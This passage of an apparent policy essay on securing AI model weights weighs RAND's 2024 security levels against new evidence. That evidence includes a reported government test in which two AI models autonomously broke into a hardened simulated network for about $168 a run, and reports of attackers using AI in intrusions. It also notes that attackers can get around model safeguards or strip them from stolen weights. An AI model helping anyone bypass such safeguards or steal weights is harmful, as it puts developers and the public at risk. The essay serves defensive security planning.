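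Anthropic's policy raises a third possibility, reducing the number of attackers developers must defend against. The policy bases its recommended security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. Such a regime would make custody cheaper, but relaxing any controls in the hope of one would be reckless.

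### What $168 buys

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. These results suggest that the attackers' budgets in RAND's 2024 scale are out of date.

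The institute had hardened the network and had not planted any way in, and both models did original security research to get through. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

At $168 a run, the $1,000 budget that RAND allots to a hobbyist covers about six attempts. The $10,000 budget for a lone professional covers about 60, and the $1 million budget for a ten-person team covers about 6,000. RAND also allots that team several months.

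The conditions favoured the attacker, however. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A hobbyist who pays for the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra faces the safeguards, and a real company has staff who can disconnect a machine. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network, which is a different task from getting a terabyte out past a limit on outgoing data.

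The safeguards are the least durable of these protections. An attacker can try to get around them, wait for a comparable open-weight model, or steal a model and remove its safeguards. The first theft of a strong hacking model would make every other developer's weights easier to steal.

Attackers outside the laboratory already use AI. In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes operations by attackers ranging from state services to lone individuals, most of which relied on AI to carry out or coordinate the attack. The same month, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, so the intruders were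 not hostile. Breaking into a company also falls well short of copying its weights. Even so, three people from a small firm would rank well below the ten-person team that SL3 is supposed to stop, according to RAND's table.

Whether a level from 2024 now protects less depends on how the level is defined. If SL3 means withstanding whatever ten professionals with $1 million can do, it protects as well as ever, but a developer needs stronger defences to keep meeting it and can drop below it without changing anything. If SL3 means the list of measures that RAND published in 2024, a developer can keep its rating while the protection declines. A quoted rating should therefore include the date of the test and the AI models the testers were allowed to use.
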